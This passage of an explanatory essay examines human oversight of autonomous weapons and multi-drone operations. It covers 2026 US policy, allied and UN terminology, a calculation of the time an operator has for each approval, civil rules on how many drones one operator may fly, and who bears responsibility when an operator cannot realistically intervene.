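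### What changed in 2026

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this gave the directive its first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with an outside regulator.

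The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Grosvenor and colleagues want a stricter definition for their own applications, one that requires a check able to refuse an action before it happens. The difference matters more as the number of aircraft grows, because corrective action depends on someone noticing the problem, whereas an automatic check can refuse an action even if the operator is looking at another aircraft.

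US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum, concerned that a rapid update to the directive could shorten testing or limit people's ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using the update to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse the directive's categories.

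Bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether "consistently" would cover an operator who divides attention equally among twelve weapons and so can watch each one for only five seconds a minute. The House Armed Services Committee wanted to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover software that draws up a target list before any operator sees it, a stage when there is usually more time to check.

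Rules also need people to enforce them. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A congressional watchdog reported that, according to officials, AI projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

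### Other countries and the international talks

Allies use different terms for the human role. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, compares several of them. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and aims for "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

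"Control" suggests that a person can change what happens, while "oversight" might mean only watching. The two may differ little in practice, because the British wording lets context determine how much involvement is enough. An operator with 30 seconds to veto a plan could satisfy any or none of these phrases, depending on who interprets "appropriate" or "meaningful".

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in a group of experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft text. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums still had not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

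### Seconds per decision

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Suppose each aircraft needs one approval every two minutes, and the operator should be busy no more than 70% of the time. An operator with no other work then has 42 seconds in each minute for approvals.

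| Aircraft | Approvals per minute | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 21 seconds |
| 8 | 4 | 10.5 seconds |
| 12 | 6 | 7 seconds |
| 24 | 12 | 3.5 seconds |

For a proper check, the operator would need to open the picture, confirm what it shows, look for people nearby and make sure no other aircraft is in the way. If this takes 20 seconds, the operator can manage about two checks a minute, which is enough for four aircraft. With twelve aircraft, the operator could handle a request from each only once every six minutes or so.

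The harm from rushing approvals depends on how often the software is wrong. An operator who approves six proposals a minute handles 360 an hour. If one in 100 is wrong and the operator catches half of those, nearly two wrong actions an hour go ahead. That rate may be acceptable for moving waypoints, but it clearly isn't for releasing weapons.

One solution is to slow the requests. Another is for the operator to approve an area, a time limit and a type of target before the mission. The operator might then spend ten minutes on one careful judgment instead of seven seconds on each of many. But that judgment may be out of date by the time the weapon is used. If a bus enters the area an hour after the approval, the operator will not have considered it, so the weapon has to recognise the bus or refer the decision to the operator.

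More time doesn't guarantee better judgment either. As the Patriot cases showed, an operator also needs evidence that could reveal a mistake.

### Civil rules on the number of aircraft

US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, allow a pilot to fly only one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver, as it did for Wing in 2025. The FAA can tailor each waiver's conditions to the operation, but it has to examine each case separately.

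In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The proposal would give more responsibility to the company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, while flight coordinators would monitor flights and step in when necessary. Delivery companies with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 drones active at once. This limit applies to the company as a whole and doesn't set how many drones each coordinator may oversee.

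In the European Union, an organisation that wants one person to fly several drones generally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The usual method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, considers the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and whether the displays and controls suit the mission. The acceptable number of drones can therefore depend on the operation.

A fixed ratio is easy to understand and enforce, since an inspector only has to count. It also protects operators from managers who want to add one more aircraft. But any single number would be wrong for many operations. A limit of four aircraft might suit the simulated wildfire described earlier, but it would restrict Wing's deliveries for little benefit. A limit of 76, the average in Wing's simulation, would be too high to be useful for the wildfire.

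A requirement to show safe performance can take these differences into account, but the evidence is hard to collect. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 1% of serious problems, the company would need about 300 realistic tests without a miss. Wing's study included only twelve weather changes across all its pilots' sessions. A company could also choose easy tests, or train its pilots for the exact faults it plans to test.

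Combining the two rules would probably work better than using either alone. A regulator could start with a low limit and raise it as a company demonstrates good performance, including when several aircraft need help at once. The limit should fall in bad weather or when a colleague is absent, because a number of aircraft that is safe in normal conditions may not be safe then. Wing's permissions have grown in roughly this way.

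### In charge but unable to intervene

A rule can make an operator responsible without giving them a real chance to prevent an accident. In the earlier example of a 30-second veto, most plans took effect before the operator could finish reading them, but the log would still list the operator as the person in charge. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of role a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a failure of the larger system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

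Some philosophers argue that it may be unfair to blame anyone for an autonomous weapon's attack if the operator could not stop it, the commander could not predict it and the programmer did not intend it. Formally assigning responsibility to the operator would not make the operator deserve the blame.

One reply is that commanders are responsible for choosing to use a weapon whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, just as an artillery officer is responsible for firing a shell that can't be recalled. This argument is strong when the commander knew the risk, for example that the software often confuses buses with military trucks, but weaker when the testers missed the fault and the commander had good reason to trust the weapon.

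In international criminal law, the doctrine of command responsibility can make commanders liable for crimes by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to act. The doctrine does not easily extend to autonomous aircraft, because software does not commit crimes in the legal sense. Prosecutors would therefore usually have to show that the commander's own decision was unlawful.

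Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. Designers choose what the display shows, managers decide how many aircraft each operator gets, and senior officials approve the system. The company-level duties in the Part 108 proposal follow this logic. But each person could then blame someone else, so an organisation has to record who made each choice and what evidence they had.

Taking the job is a fair basis for holding operators responsible only if they can refuse an extra aircraft, or hand one over, without damaging their careers. An operator who warned a manager that twelve aircraft were too many, but had to fly them anyway, has a strong case for passing the blame to their superiors.

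An investigator could ask whether the operator had the information to recognise the problem, enough time to act, a control that worked and the authority to use it. An operator who had all of these and ignored a clear warning should be held responsible. If the operator had seven seconds to act and a screen that showed only the software's conclusion, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who decided how many aircraft the operator would supervise and approved the display.
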